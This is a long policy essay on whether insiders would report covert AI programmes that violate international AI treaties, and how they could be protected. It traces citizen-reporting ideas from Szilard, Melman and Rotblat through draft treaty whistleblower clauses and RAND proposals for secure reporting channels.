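# Insider Reporting of AI Treaty Violations When Disclosure Counts as Treason

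## The problem: reporting a secret AI programme against one's own state

In insider reporting of treaty violations, a person with inside knowledge discloses that a state is breaking an agreement with other states. Under an AI treaty, states agree to limit how they develop AI. One of them might hide a programme that the treaty forbids or that it should have declared (a covert AI programme). Someone who works on, supplies, guards or governs the programme (an insider) might then tell the inspectorate, the international body or other treaty party that checks compliance. The insider's own state may regard this as espionage or treason. How much a treaty can rely on insiders therefore depends on whether people would report under that threat, and on whether anyone could believe and protect them if they did.

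Suppose an engineer works at a data centre in a country at war. Her government has declared the site under an AI treaty as a place that runs an existing, permitted model for hospitals and ministries. While looking into a slowdown, she finds that a single job has taken over 10,000 of the site's chips. The job answers no user requests, runs around the clock and saves a new copy of a model every few hours, as a training run does. She works out that it will exceed the treaty's limit within the month. Her manager tells her that the work is secret and reminds her of the undertaking she signed. She could call the treaty's inspectorate, but the country shelling her city sits on its board.

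### What a treaty might limit, and what insiders know

An AI treaty would need limits that can be measured. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers two kinds of violation: training runs that exceed an agreed amount of computation, and data centres that are undeclared or exceed an agreed size. Computation is counted in FLOPs, or single arithmetical operations, and the largest AI systems of 2024 had taken roughly 10^25 of them to train. A treaty could also restrict the data or algorithms that developers use in training, or cap capability itself. In November 2026 OpenAI suggested industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 2026). OpenAI was addressing other companies, but a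 treaty could use the same measure.

Some of this is visible from outside. Chips give off heat, which infrared satellites can pick up, and they draw a lot of electricity. Suppose each of the engineer's 10,000 chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 a second and reach 10^25 in about 29 days. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, the site draws 14 megawatts throughout. An inspector with a good meter can therefore work out that the site *could* have done a forbidden training run. But the chips would draw roughly the same power if they were answering questions from hospitals, as the government says they are.

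Better meters narrow the gap but don't close it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes tamper-detecting power meters and monitors for the traffic between chips, but notes that they cannot verify what happens inside the computation. A determined state can also block outside observation altogether. Wasil and colleagues list obvious ways to do this: put the data centre underground, release its heat into a large body of water, build it inside a power plant, or spread the computing over several smaller sites.

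Chips that nobody has declared are a separate headache. Customs records can reveal a suspicious surge in imports, but a state that makes its own chips, or makes do with old ones, leaves no such trail. Smuggling leaves a false one. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that 7% of China's advanced computing power would come from smuggled chips by the end of 2027 and nearly a third from renting data centres overseas, as reported in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Those figures concern American export controls, and they predate a tightening of the rules in November 2026. Still, they suggest how much hardware can sit outside a country's official count even when a rival is looking for it. (Renting has an odd side effect. A technician at a rented data centre abroad usually owes no allegiance to the tenant's government,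 so reporting the tenant would not be treason. She would probably also know less about what the tenant was up to.)

Forbidden research is the hardest violation to detect from a distance, because a dozen people can test a new training method on too few chips to produce a noticeable heat signature.

In all these cases an insider may know the answer. The engineer has read the job's logs, a purchasing clerk has seen the invoices, a guard has counted the lorries, and an official who signed the false declaration knows that it was false, which no instrument could establish. An insider may also know early, while the programme is still only a budget line and an excavated site.

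Insiders can also be mistaken, because secret programmes tell each person only what he or she needs to know (compartmentalisation). An engineer has no way of knowing whether her government has notified the inspectorate of a particular training run in a confidential annex. Wasil and colleagues expect a cheating state to tighten secrecy and keep the organisation small, so that few people know enough to report anything. They also expect it to block employees, physically or digitally, from reaching whoever verifies the treaty.

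A treaty might depend less on insiders if hardware could verify compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to install special-purpose verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked. Other experts are much less optimistic. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. If the optimists are right, the engineer's report becomes less important, because the hardware at her declared site would already have revealed the violation. But that hardware would not help at a site that no inspector had ever entered, where an insider could remain the best source, or the only one.

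### Whistleblower, defector, recruited source, leaker

Suppose the engineer decides to tell someone. If she contacts the inspectorate on her own initiative and stays in her job, she is a whistleblower, meaning an insider who reports wrongdoing to someone able to act on it and does not work for a foreign intelligence service. If she crosses a border, asks another state for protection and tells its officials what she knows, she is a defector. If she keeps her job and agrees to meet an intelligence officer from that state every month, she is a recruited source. If she sends the logs to a newspaper, relying on publicity to make somebody act, she is a leaker to the press.

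People can move between these roles. A whistleblower who gets no reply may go to a journalist. If someone does reply and asks for more documents, that person may turn out to be an intelligence officer. But the moral differences between the roles are large. A recruited source works for a foreign government, perhaps for money, whereas a whistleblower may believe she is holding her own government to its treaty commitments.

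The law cares much less about this. Three offences matter most, and their exact wording varies from one national statute to the next:

- **Treason** is betrayal of the state by someone who owes it allegiance, typically by making war on it or by helping its enemies.
- **Espionage** is gathering or passing on secret information, usually about defence, to benefit a foreign power or to injure one's own state.
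- **Disclosure of state secrets** is revealing protected information to anyone who lacks the authority to receive it. It can be a crime even when no foreign power is involved.

From a prosecutor's point of view, whichever route the engineer took, she had access to a secret through her job and gave it to someone her government had not cleared. The inspectorate employs foreigners and passes its findings to member states, and under a two-party treaty the inspectorate is the rival state itself. A newspaper reveals the secret to everyone, including the rival. Her reasons may earn her a lighter sentence, but under a strict secrecy law they need not affect her guilt. Even an honest prosecutor may be unable to tell whether she acted out of conscience or for pay, because an encrypted message to a foreign official looks much the same in both cases.

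The government also has a motive for not trying very hard to distinguish a whistleblower from a spy. Calling the insider a whistleblower would concede that there was a violation to report. A spying charge lets the state deny the violation, and often lets it try her in a closed court.

A treaty could try to stop disclosure from counting as treason by giving citizens a right, or even a duty, to report their own government's violations (citizen reporting). Some draft AI treaties also contain clauses that protect insiders. These provisions help an insider only if her own country's courts will uphold them.

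### The state of AI agreements in late 2026

No binding treaty that limits AI development appears to exist as of December 2026. The closest step towards one is a set of talks between the United States and China. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September and parted "without a formal AI agreement", as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). They did set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and the channel to send direct alerts about serious incidents, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed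 on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen that month. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent described a further understanding that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, but no written statement from the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. By December, even the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and Bessent and his Chinese counterpart did not appear to have held a follow-up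 meeting in Shenzhen, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which drew on the South China Morning Post.

The incident channel, if it is created, will be for governments. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described the likely sequence in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each country would first need a domestic system that requires big AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. At each step, someone in authority would decide what to pass on. That may work for an accident that both sides want to contain, but it would not help the engineer, because the government that had to notify the other would be the one running the secret programme.

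Firm limits on AI development remain proposals, and the most concrete of them are domestic. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation on 30 November under which companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor (*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Common Dreams, 2026). An employee who reported a breach of such a law would be telling her own government about a company, which can end a career but is far from treason.

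The United States and China already suspect each other. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes an American worry that China might hold a secret advantage in AI that benchmarks miss. She thinks much of the wider anxiety about losing to China is ill-informed. If so, an insider's true report under a future treaty might settle a doubt that satellites could not, but there would also be people ready to believe a false one.

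### What war changes

In peacetime the engineer might have resigned, waited a few months, gone on holiday and called the inspectorate from a hotel. War rules out most of that. Governments at war often stop people with secret knowledge from leaving the country, and sometimes all men of fighting age. The enemy's embassy has shut, and the police may be watching any neutral one. Censors may read the post and monitor the networks.

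War also affects the people around her. A colleague who would once have kept quiet about her disclosure may be more willing to report her now that he has a son at the front. She may have a child there too. The argument for the programme also gets stronger, or at least feels stronger, because if the new model might shorten the war, a limit that her government accepted in quieter times can seem dispensable. The government may even claim that the war has suspended the treaty and that there is therefore no violation to report.

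The charges and penalties an insider faces can depend on whether the state is at war. Where treason means helping an enemy, a prosecutor in peacetime may have no enemy to name, and must then use espionage or secrecy laws instead. In wartime there is an enemy, and the insider may also face a military court, a longer sentence and, in some countries, the death penalty.

Arguments based on peacetime whistleblowing leave out who receives the report. In wartime, the state most eager to learn of a hidden training run is the one fighting the engineer's own. A report that in peacetime might lead to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a site suspected of a violation, might instead lead to a missile strike with the night shift still inside the building. She can try to avoid this by writing to a neutral government or an international inspectorate, but she cannot control who reads the message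 after that.

War also makes a true report harder to believe. Inspectors can hardly visit a data centre in a country under bombardment, so nobody can check an insider's story there. Both sides also have reasons to invent insiders, the attacker to justify a strike and the defender to send the enemy's bombers to the wrong place. A careful inspectorate would want documents or a second witness, and each document the insider copies gives her employer another chance to catch her.

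### Where evidence can come from

No AI treaty is in force, so there is no record of insiders reporting violations of one. The evidence comes from plans for such treaties and from older secrets, mostly nuclear, chemical and biological. Proposals for disarmament and AI treaties contain the protections their drafters thought an insider would need, most of them untried. Statutes set out the penalties an insider could face, and trials of people who exposed secret weapons work show how courts applied those statutes when the defendant pleaded conscience. Histories of defectors and wartime informants are the best guide to how much one person can know and how long it takes others to believe it, though they over-represent people whose reports eventually came out. Records of rewards, asylum and resettlement can show whether governments kept their promises to such people. Estimating how often insiders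 speak up also requires counting those who kept quiet, which can only be done with surveys, samples of past cases and rough arithmetic. Most people who answer such surveys do so in peacetime and under no threat of prosecution.

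## Earlier proposals for citizens to report forbidden weapons

In 1946 the physicist Leo Szilard argued that citizens should help check whether their own governments kept disarmament agreements, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023). In the late 1950s Lewis Bohn of the RAND Corporation and Seymour Melman, an engineering professor at Columbia University, separately developed this idea into a method of inspection. Melman called it "inspection by the people". Bohn called it nonphysical inspection because it looks for people's knowledge of violations rather than for buildings or materials. Bansak (2012) describes this knowledge as signals that "exist in the minds of human beings".

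Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, described gaps in ordinary inspection. Aircraft could not find missiles that a state had already hidden, engineers could build some guidance systems from parts sold in radio shops, and nobody knew how to check a state's declared stock of old weapons. But large-scale secret production needs many people. Melman estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's larger countries or regions. An intercontinental missile cost about $2 million to make, equivalent to 400,000 hours of labor at $5 an hour, or 200 working years. The whole arsenal would therefore take 40,000 to 80,000 working years, in almost every skilled industrial trade. A government that wanted to finish within two years would need at least 20,000 workers, any one of whom could defect and expose the whole operation.

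The argument depends heavily on how many people understand the programme. If each of 20,000 such people independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. With 200 people, which might be enough for a covert AI programme, it is about 2%. These totals include only people who know what they are working on, and Melman conceded that many American workers already made parts without knowing what they were for.

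Melman also pointed out that Germany in the 1920s and Jewish organisations in Palestine had armed in secret with the help of people who believed in the cause. He thought a government that ruled by terror might get the same silence from people who hated it. In the Soviet Union and its allies, the countries Western governments most wanted to inspect, a treaty might have to rely almost entirely on official inspectors, although he thought their presence and repeated appeals for help might gradually make people more willing to talk.

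### Rewards, asylum and immunity

Informants would need protection if they were to come forward. Melman wanted the inspectorate to protect them automatically, by keeping them safe locally for a time and helping them move to another country. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn went further in a clause they drafted for a revised United Nations Charter, quoted in *Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993). Under their clause, anyone with information about a violation would have to report it immediately to a UN inspection service. The General Assembly would make rules for rewarding informants and giving them and their families asylum, and no nation could penalise them "directly, or indirectly".

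That immunity covers information "with respect to any violation", but it may not cover an honest mistake. If the engineer at the wartime data centre reported a training run that her government had declared in a confidential annex, a prosecutor could argue that there was no violation and therefore no immunity.

Szilard returned to the subject in *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961), a work of fiction, where he suggested a tax-free reward of a million dollars, which the accused government would pay and could reclaim if the information turned out to be wrong. Portnoy (1971) recounts in *Arms Control Procedure* that Szilard also imagined offices where an informant could walk in with his family, make a statement and receive asylum. Bringing his family would leave the state with fewer hostages. But the scheme relies on the government he has just exposed to pay the reward, let the family leave the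 country and keep its police away from the offices. Portnoy found it hard to imagine how anyone could deliver the reward or protect the informant's right to travel if that government was hostile.

Rotblat distrusted the money for a different reason. He thought people should report out of moral obligation, and that large rewards might attract liars.

### What a reporting channel needs

Barry Portnoy, writing in a Cornell University law journal, set out four conditions for such a system to work:

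1. Enough people must be willing to report violations.
2. They must have a secure way of reaching the authority that receives reports.
3. A willing person must be likely to learn of a violation and to recognise it as one.
4. The authority must be able to find out whether a report is true.

He expected willingness to report to be the hardest to secure. His best hope was a treaty that people saw as good for themselves and their country, so that patriotism would favour reporting. Most respondents to polls in 1958 and 1964 said they would report violations, but the question was hypothetical. Nobody put these schemes into practice, so a treaty's drafters can learn from them what a reporting channel needs, but not whether anyone would use it.

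Several writers proposed ways for citizens to contact the inspectorate. Bohn suggested telephone offices that would take anonymous calls, so that a wiretap would not identify the caller. The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung wanted a small radio in every home, tuned to the inspectorate's wavelength. Portnoy thought such schemes were too intrusive for governments to accept and preferred the ordinary post. Melman had devised a way for an inspectorate to test the post for interference. Its staff would constantly send letters and parcels from all over the country to its published address. If one went missing or showed signs of tampering, they would know that somebody was interfering with the mail. Melman also suggested choosing inks, papers and adhesives that would make tampering easier to spot.

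This is a clever test, provided that the censors can't tell the inspectorate's letters from real ones. But it only checks whether letters arrive intact. The police can let every letter through and still record who uses the postbox. In wartime the test may fail altogether, because a government that openly censors foreign mail can explain away every opened envelope. Electronic messages have a similar weakness. Bryan Lee, in WMD Junction's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media*, points out that states control the gateways to the internet and that people who share information on social networks are not anonymous. An inspectorate's test messages could all arrive without revealing that the police had recorded each sender.

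Whether anyone would notice a violation depends on what the treaty forbids. Portnoy compared two nuclear agreements. If the United States and the Soviet Union froze their arsenals at roughly 1,500 missiles each, neither could build enough extra missiles to matter without many thousands of citizens knowing. If they abolished nuclear weapons, a handful of scientists and politicians could cheat by making three or four suitcase-sized bombs. AI treaties could face either situation, depending on whether cheating requires a vast new data centre or a better training method that a small team can test.

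People might also fail to understand what they had seen. Melman and Portnoy both wanted the inspectorate to publicise telltale signs, such as unusually precise machining or a particular sort of accident. An AI inspectorate could tell technicians to look out for jobs like the one the engineer found, but a government running such a job could read the same advice and split the job up.

Portnoy thought insiders would be particularly useful early on, because they could report research and production while there was still time to negotiate or respond. Satellites and seismometers could detect weapons once a state tested or deployed them. Insiders might also know things that no satellite could see. He proposed trying the system on a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads, because a photograph could not show how many warheads a missile carried. A power meter at a data centre has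 a similar limitation.

The inspectorate would still have to sort true reports from false ones, which might come from well-meaning people who were mistaken or from a cheating state that wanted to swamp it. Portnoy modeled his solution on the European Commission on Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 applications since 1953 and had rejected about 95% of them without asking the accused government to comment. Only about 18 cases had gone on to a higher body.

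Under his version, the authority would first pass each report to the rival power, which would compare it with intelligence from its own satellites and spies. If the rival still had serious concerns, the accused state would have to explain itself, produce documents and, where necessary, admit inspectors. If it could not clear its name and would not correct the violation, it would face sanctions.

The first step is the dangerous one for the informant because it sends her information straight to the rival. In wartime the rival may be the enemy, and sending it information is what a treason prosecutor needs to prove. Portnoy worried instead that the reports might reveal legitimate military secrets. He hoped that both sides would behave reasonably because both wanted the treaty to last, but admitted that international politics often doesn't work like that. He recommended using citizens' reports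 at first only to supplement conventional inspection.

Rotblat proposed stricter screening, in which the authority would ignore anonymous reports, investigate the good faith of everyone else who reported, and perhaps punish deliberate lies. This would reduce hoaxes but also exclude Bohn's anonymous callers, who may have the most to fear. An inspectorate could learn the engineer's name and keep it from member states. But once it put her evidence to her government, investigators could list everyone with access to those logs, and the list would be short if the programme was well compartmentalised.

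### Making disclosure a legal duty

Joseph Rotblat, a Manhattan Project physicist who later helped found the Pugwash movement of scientists against nuclear weapons, revived the idea of citizen reporting after the Cold War. He wanted a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons to require every member to pass a law making it both a right and a civic duty to report violations. The law would allow citizens to give state secrets to the inspectorate, at least where the secrets concerned a violation. A citizen who did so would be obeying her own country's law, so the state could no longer call her disclosure treason. Bohn had wanted to go further and make it a crime to conceal a violation from the inspectorate. He also thought that a government that failed to publicise this law should be treated as having committed a major violation.

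Rotblat expected governments to object on grounds of sovereignty. He replied that states give up some sovereignty in every treaty, and that even the British Parliament had accepted that European Community law took precedence over its own.

In a country that means to keep the treaty, such a law could do a lot of good. It would protect an official who reported a rogue laboratory from prosecution under an old secrecy statute, and make clear to judges which obligation came first. But a government that cheats can repeal the law or suspend it in an emergency. Doing so openly would at least warn the other members that something was wrong, which is an advantage of having the law. A government that wanted to avoid attention could instead leave the law in place, charge an engineer who reported a violation with spying, and try her in secret. If she pleaded her duty to report, the court could rule that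 the programme was lawful without publishing any of the evidence.

Portnoy thought that catching a government suppressing informants would itself be evidence of a violation, and that the inspectorate could make spot checks. But the inspectorate would first have to learn that an informant had been arrested. Melman had suggested that legal systems other than national ones might have to deal with violations, but an outside court could not free an imprisoned informant. Even in peacetime, many countries give informants little legal protection, and Lee writes that most states have failed to pass or enforce even basic laws for whistleblowers in companies.

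Portnoy also doubted that a legal duty would persuade people to act. He argued that when a government's policies contradict each other, people tend to do nothing, particularly if changed circumstances seem to justify breaking the treaty. War is about as large a change as there could be. The engineer would have one law telling her to report, a secrecy undertaking telling her to keep quiet, and a manager who had made clear which he cared about. Breaking the secrecy undertaking would also carry the greater risk of prosecution, because a government that is hiding a programme has every reason to prosecute people who expose it and no reason to prosecute people for failing to report it.

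Rotblat did not design his system for a world at war, so none of this would have surprised him much. He wrote that an atmosphere of trust was essential even to begin negotiating the treaty, and that the attempt would have had no chance during the Cold War. He also assumed a United Nations strong enough to enforce the agreement. On those assumptions, even Saddam Hussein's Iraq would face an awkward choice. If it stayed out of the treaty, other states would presume that it wanted nuclear weapons and impose sanctions. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, and a few genuine reports could be enough to start an investigation. A war would destroy the trust this system depends on and would probably close the monitoring offices.

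Changing the law would not remove the feeling of betrayal, so Rotblat called for a "loyalty to mankind". People already belong to families, professions and nations, he argued, and loyalty to a larger group takes precedence because the larger group gives all its members more security. Since nuclear weapons threatened the whole species, people should extend their loyalty to it, which would add to their patriotism without replacing it. He thought scientists had already partly done so, because their work crosses borders. His claim about security is the weak point, because someone under bombardment is protected by her own army's air defences and attacked by other members of mankind. The argument would be more persuasive if she believed that the secret AI system endangered her own side as well.

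Rotblat also suggested a less dangerous method. Organisations of scientists could keep a register of experts and notice when someone changed jobs or stopped publishing, or when an institution recruited more young engineers than its stated work required. A colleague who notices that a leading AI researcher has stopped publishing need not hold any secrets or break any oath. She can tell the inspectorate where to look, even though she doesn't know what the researcher is doing.

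### Khrushchev's promise and the Rotblat clause

At least one head of government, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, endorsed citizen reporting. In September 1960 a scientist asked him whether he would turn the whole population into an inspection force that reported violations of disarmament to an international agency. According to the New York Times report that Portnoy quotes, Khrushchev said he was "ready to undersign such a proposal at any time". The promise committed him to little, since he was answering a question from the audience and had no treaty to sign. Portnoy noted in 1971 that both the Soviet Union and the United States had laws with severe penalties for revealing information about national security.

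By then governments had largely lost interest. Al-Sayed and colleagues attribute this to American fears of spying and to the surveillance planes and satellites that let states watch each other without citizens' help.

Rotblat suggested putting a duty to report into every new treaty to test whether governments would accept it. A chance came in 2017, when about 130 states negotiated a ban on nuclear weapons. In *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017) called for a "Rotblat clause" that would require each member to pass laws obliging citizens to report *possible* violations and protecting those who did. That wording would have protected people who made honest mistakes better than Clark and Sohn's. They submitted a working paper to the conference on 22 June, about a month after delegates received a first draft of the treaty.

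The states did not agree to the Rotblat clause, and Al-Sayed and colleagues, two of whom had proposed it, give no reason. It may have arrived too late, or governments may have disliked inviting their citizens to inform on them. In many ways these were easy governments to ask, since almost all had already accepted international inspection of their nuclear material. The NPT Briefing Book's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) records that the treaty entered into force on 22 January 2021.

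## How AI treaty proposals would protect insiders

The Rotblat clause would have obliged people to report their own governments. Recent AI treaty proposals are more modest and would only have governments leave insiders alone and help them get away. The most detailed text is *Article X* of a draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty would forbid countries from developing such AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives another version of the treaty, dated November 2025, with a commentary on each article.

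### What Article X promises

Article X protects anyone who gives "credible information" "in good faith" about a violation that has happened or is being planned. It covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers, as well as relatives and close associates who help the whistleblower or whom the disclosure puts at risk. Reportable violations include hidden chips, forbidden training and false declarations, so the engineer at the wartime data centre and her family would qualify.

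The good-faith test protects people who make honest mistakes better than the clause Clark and Sohn wrote for the United Nations. If the engineer's training run turned out to be in a confidential annex, she could still say that she had reported it honestly. A prosecutor would then argue about the word "credible", and Article X doesn't specify who decides what it means.

One clause lets an insider take information to the inspectorate or to any state that has joined the treaty. Governments would probably fight this clause hardest. As written, someone who sincerely believes he is exposing a violation could meet a rival state's intelligence officer every month and claim the same protection as someone who sends the inspectorate a single letter.

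States must prevent retaliation against all these people. Article X lists dismissal, threats, violence, criminal action, imprisonment and restrictions on movement, among other things. It also cancels any contract term that would limit a protected disclosure, so the secrecy agreement the engineer signed would have no force as a contract. The ban on criminal action implies that her country must also stop using its secrecy laws against people like her, but in many countries judges will keep applying a statute until the legislature changes it.

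Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty requires states to penalise people who do forbidden research. Article X bars retaliation for reporting, but it doesn't specify whether someone who took part in the research and then reported it could still be punished for taking part. This is a serious gap, because participants usually know the most.

The inspectorate would run secure, confidential channels for receiving reports, and anyone who wished could report anonymously. Each state would run a domestic channel linked to these. An employee reporting a rogue company might well prefer the domestic channel, but the engineer would be foolish to use it, because the people receiving her report would work for the government she is accusing. The inspectorate and the states would have to protect her identity and reveal it only when strictly necessary. An unauthorised leak of her name would itself violate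 the treaty.

States would also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, give them safe-conduct travel papers and coordinate their journey. This is a better offer than Szilard's, which relied on the accused government to let the family leave. But a safe-conduct paper works only if the border guard has orders to honour it, and otherwise it identifies the traveller as an informant.

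Finally, mistreating a whistleblower would count as a violation of the treaty. In Scher and colleagues' version, the treaty's Executive Council could respond by demanding more monitoring, making the state give up AI hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending stronger action. But a state with a covert programme already risks all of those penalties, so jailing the engineer who reports it adds little risk and may help the state escape punishment altogether. The rule is a stronger deterrent if the inspectorate can prove the arrest but not the training run, which could happen because an engineer's disappearance may leave more witnesses than a deleted computing job.

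### From a report to an inspection

A credible report can lead to a challenge inspection. Under Article X, a majority of the Executive Council must approve the inspection, and the accused state must then open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accused state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

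Staff would struggle to move 10,000 chips in 24 hours, but they could easily stop a job and delete its files. Searching lorries would not prevent the deletion, so inspectors would have to rely on the remaining evidence, such as power records, backup copies and staff members' memories.

Scher and colleagues' version is harder on the insider. The Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either could block an inspection of itself. Both countries could also run their own verification, and the inspectorate would have to give them everything it receives, unfiltered. That is hard to reconcile with the promise to protect identities, because an American or Chinese insider's report would go to the government she was accusing. Even if she left out her name, the contents might identify her.

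Another article allows states to take "protective actions" against a project to build superintelligence. As a last resort, these include military strikes on AI hardware, and the other parties agree not to treat a measured strike as a provocation. An insider's report could supply the credible evidence an attacker needs, so the engineer's message might lead to an air strike even in peacetime. Under the draft, attackers are to limit harm to civilians where practical.

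According to the commentary, such clauses are needed because nothing in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or its inspection system protects informants from their own governments, so they have only the protection their country's laws provide. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, but Scher and colleagues think states may have to amend or supplement it to make sure it covers people who report AI violations. As precedents they cite a 1949 American law that admitted up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Both laws let the United States choose people it found useful, whereas Article X would commit states to helping people before anyone had confirmed that their information was important.

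### Who would pay the whistleblower?

Article X mentions "incentives" but does not specify a reward. Scher and colleagues say states could pay genuine whistleblowers, but warn that this might look like "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". Their concern is justified, and the source of the money adds to it.

The usual model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets and gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. The penalties in the draft AI treaty are monitoring, lost hardware and sanctions, none of which produces money to share. A fund could pay the rewards instead, but its biggest contributors might be the rival powers, and a payment from such a fund would look a lot like payment for spying to the whistleblower's own government.

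A reward might still persuade an insider who already wanted to speak but feared losing her income. It would be easier to defend if every treaty member, including her own country, paid into the fund in advance, and if she could collect only after reaching safety. Even then, she would risk prison as soon as she reported, and would be paid only if an inspection took place and found a violation.

### Why an encrypted message is not enough

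All these promises assume that the insider can reach the inspectorate without getting caught. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the most careful account of how she might in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review. They point out that the usual tools for private communication, such as the Tor network, protect a message only as it crosses the internet, so a camera can still film her typing, or a hidden program on her computer can copy each keystroke before it is encrypted. A state can also block or alter her messages.

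Under one proposal, the inspectorate would secure a building where employees could report violations privately, ideally near their workplace. The treaty would oblige the state to send relevant employees there regularly. Because visits would be compulsory, attending wouldn't mark anyone as an informant. They would all last the same time so that a long conversation wouldn't give anyone away, but someone with a complicated report would have to spread it over several visits.

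The state could cheat by sending the wrong people. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectorate check names against publications and social media, ask whether a visitor knows what someone in that job should know, and compare the number of staff with what is normal for such work. An impostor could also reveal the deception himself. Sending everybody would be impractical for the largest suppliers. The chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have around 100,000 employees, so the inspectorate would have to focus on the most relevant people. People who are not closely watched could still use Tor.

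Visitors would do more than answer questions. An employee may hold a piece of evidence without knowing it, because she has never seen what her employer told the inspectorate. Baker and colleagues would therefore let her check the declarations that relate to her own work, and they describe a cheap way to do it:

1. The employer loads its declarations onto a personal computer, for example the training code and a list of which projects use which chips.
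2. The inspectorate takes a digital fingerprint of the files, which shows whether they match what the employer has declared elsewhere, without revealing their contents.
3. The employee reads the parts that concern her. A representative of each side is in the room, but neither can see the screen or keyboard.

The inspectors learn no secrets from the screen, and the employer doesn't learn which parts the engineer spent time on. The arrangement works even if compartmentalisation keeps her from knowing whether her government has notified the inspectorate of the training run in some annex. She only has to say that the declaration in front of her doesn't match the machines she looks after, and the inspectorate can search the rest of its files.

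Both sides would agree in advance on what an insider could disclose. She could describe a suspected violation and say where to look, but could not hand over models, data or code outside a protected system. They would also agree on the inspectors' questions, so that the employer could find out from its staff whether inspectors had pressed them for trade secrets. But this safeguard would also give the employer an excuse to question every visitor about what happened in the room.

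Baker and colleagues would pay insiders only after their allegations had been independently confirmed, to discourage fabricated ones. They also suggest training, public support from political leaders and refugee status for those who report.

Baker and colleagues think it is unclear how well whistleblowing would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A state might compartmentalise the work well enough, and choose loyal enough people, for everyone involved to lie. Automation could also reduce the number of people who need to know. But whistleblowers would make other kinds of verification harder to defeat. A state that wanted to fool monitoring equipment, for example, might need specialists in attacking hardware. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States had perhaps 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate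 students. Inspectors could plausibly offer private conversations to most of a group that size.

The scheme is weakest at undeclared data centres, where an insider would be most valuable. The state can put the staff of a declared centre on a bus, but nobody at an undeclared one appears on the list. To learn about undeclared centres, the inspectorate would depend on people who also have an ordinary job somewhere it can see, such as a cooling engineer or a supplier's accountant, or on noticing that a well-known researcher no longer attends.

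### Small laboratories and sting operations

Research that needs few chips is even harder to find. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers worked out about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. Eight of these chips cost roughly $250,000 in 2025. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small, and therefore expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. Scher would support whistleblowers with anonymous channels, SEC-style rewards and asylum for their families.

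Scher also suggests sting operations, in which an agent would pretend to recruit for a secret AI project, or to rent chips for one, and catch the people who said yes. His brief entry on stings doesn't cover how they would affect people who want to report a real project.

For someone outside such a project, a sting might make reporting *more* likely. A researcher who gets a mysterious job offer can't tell whether it is a test, and telling the inspectorate is safe either way. Like Melman's test letters, fake approaches would also show how well the system worked, since the inspectorate could measure what share of the people approached reported it.

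The effect could be the opposite for someone already inside. A broker might have sold chips to a shell company and later realised what they were for. If he knows that inspectors pose as buyers, he may suspect that they have already caught him and that a report would be a confession. The engineer has to worry that her own government will send an officer who claims to work for the inspectorate and asks whether she has noticed anything odd. It could do so without any treaty, but an inspectorate known for using false identities would find it harder to convince her that its staff were genuine.

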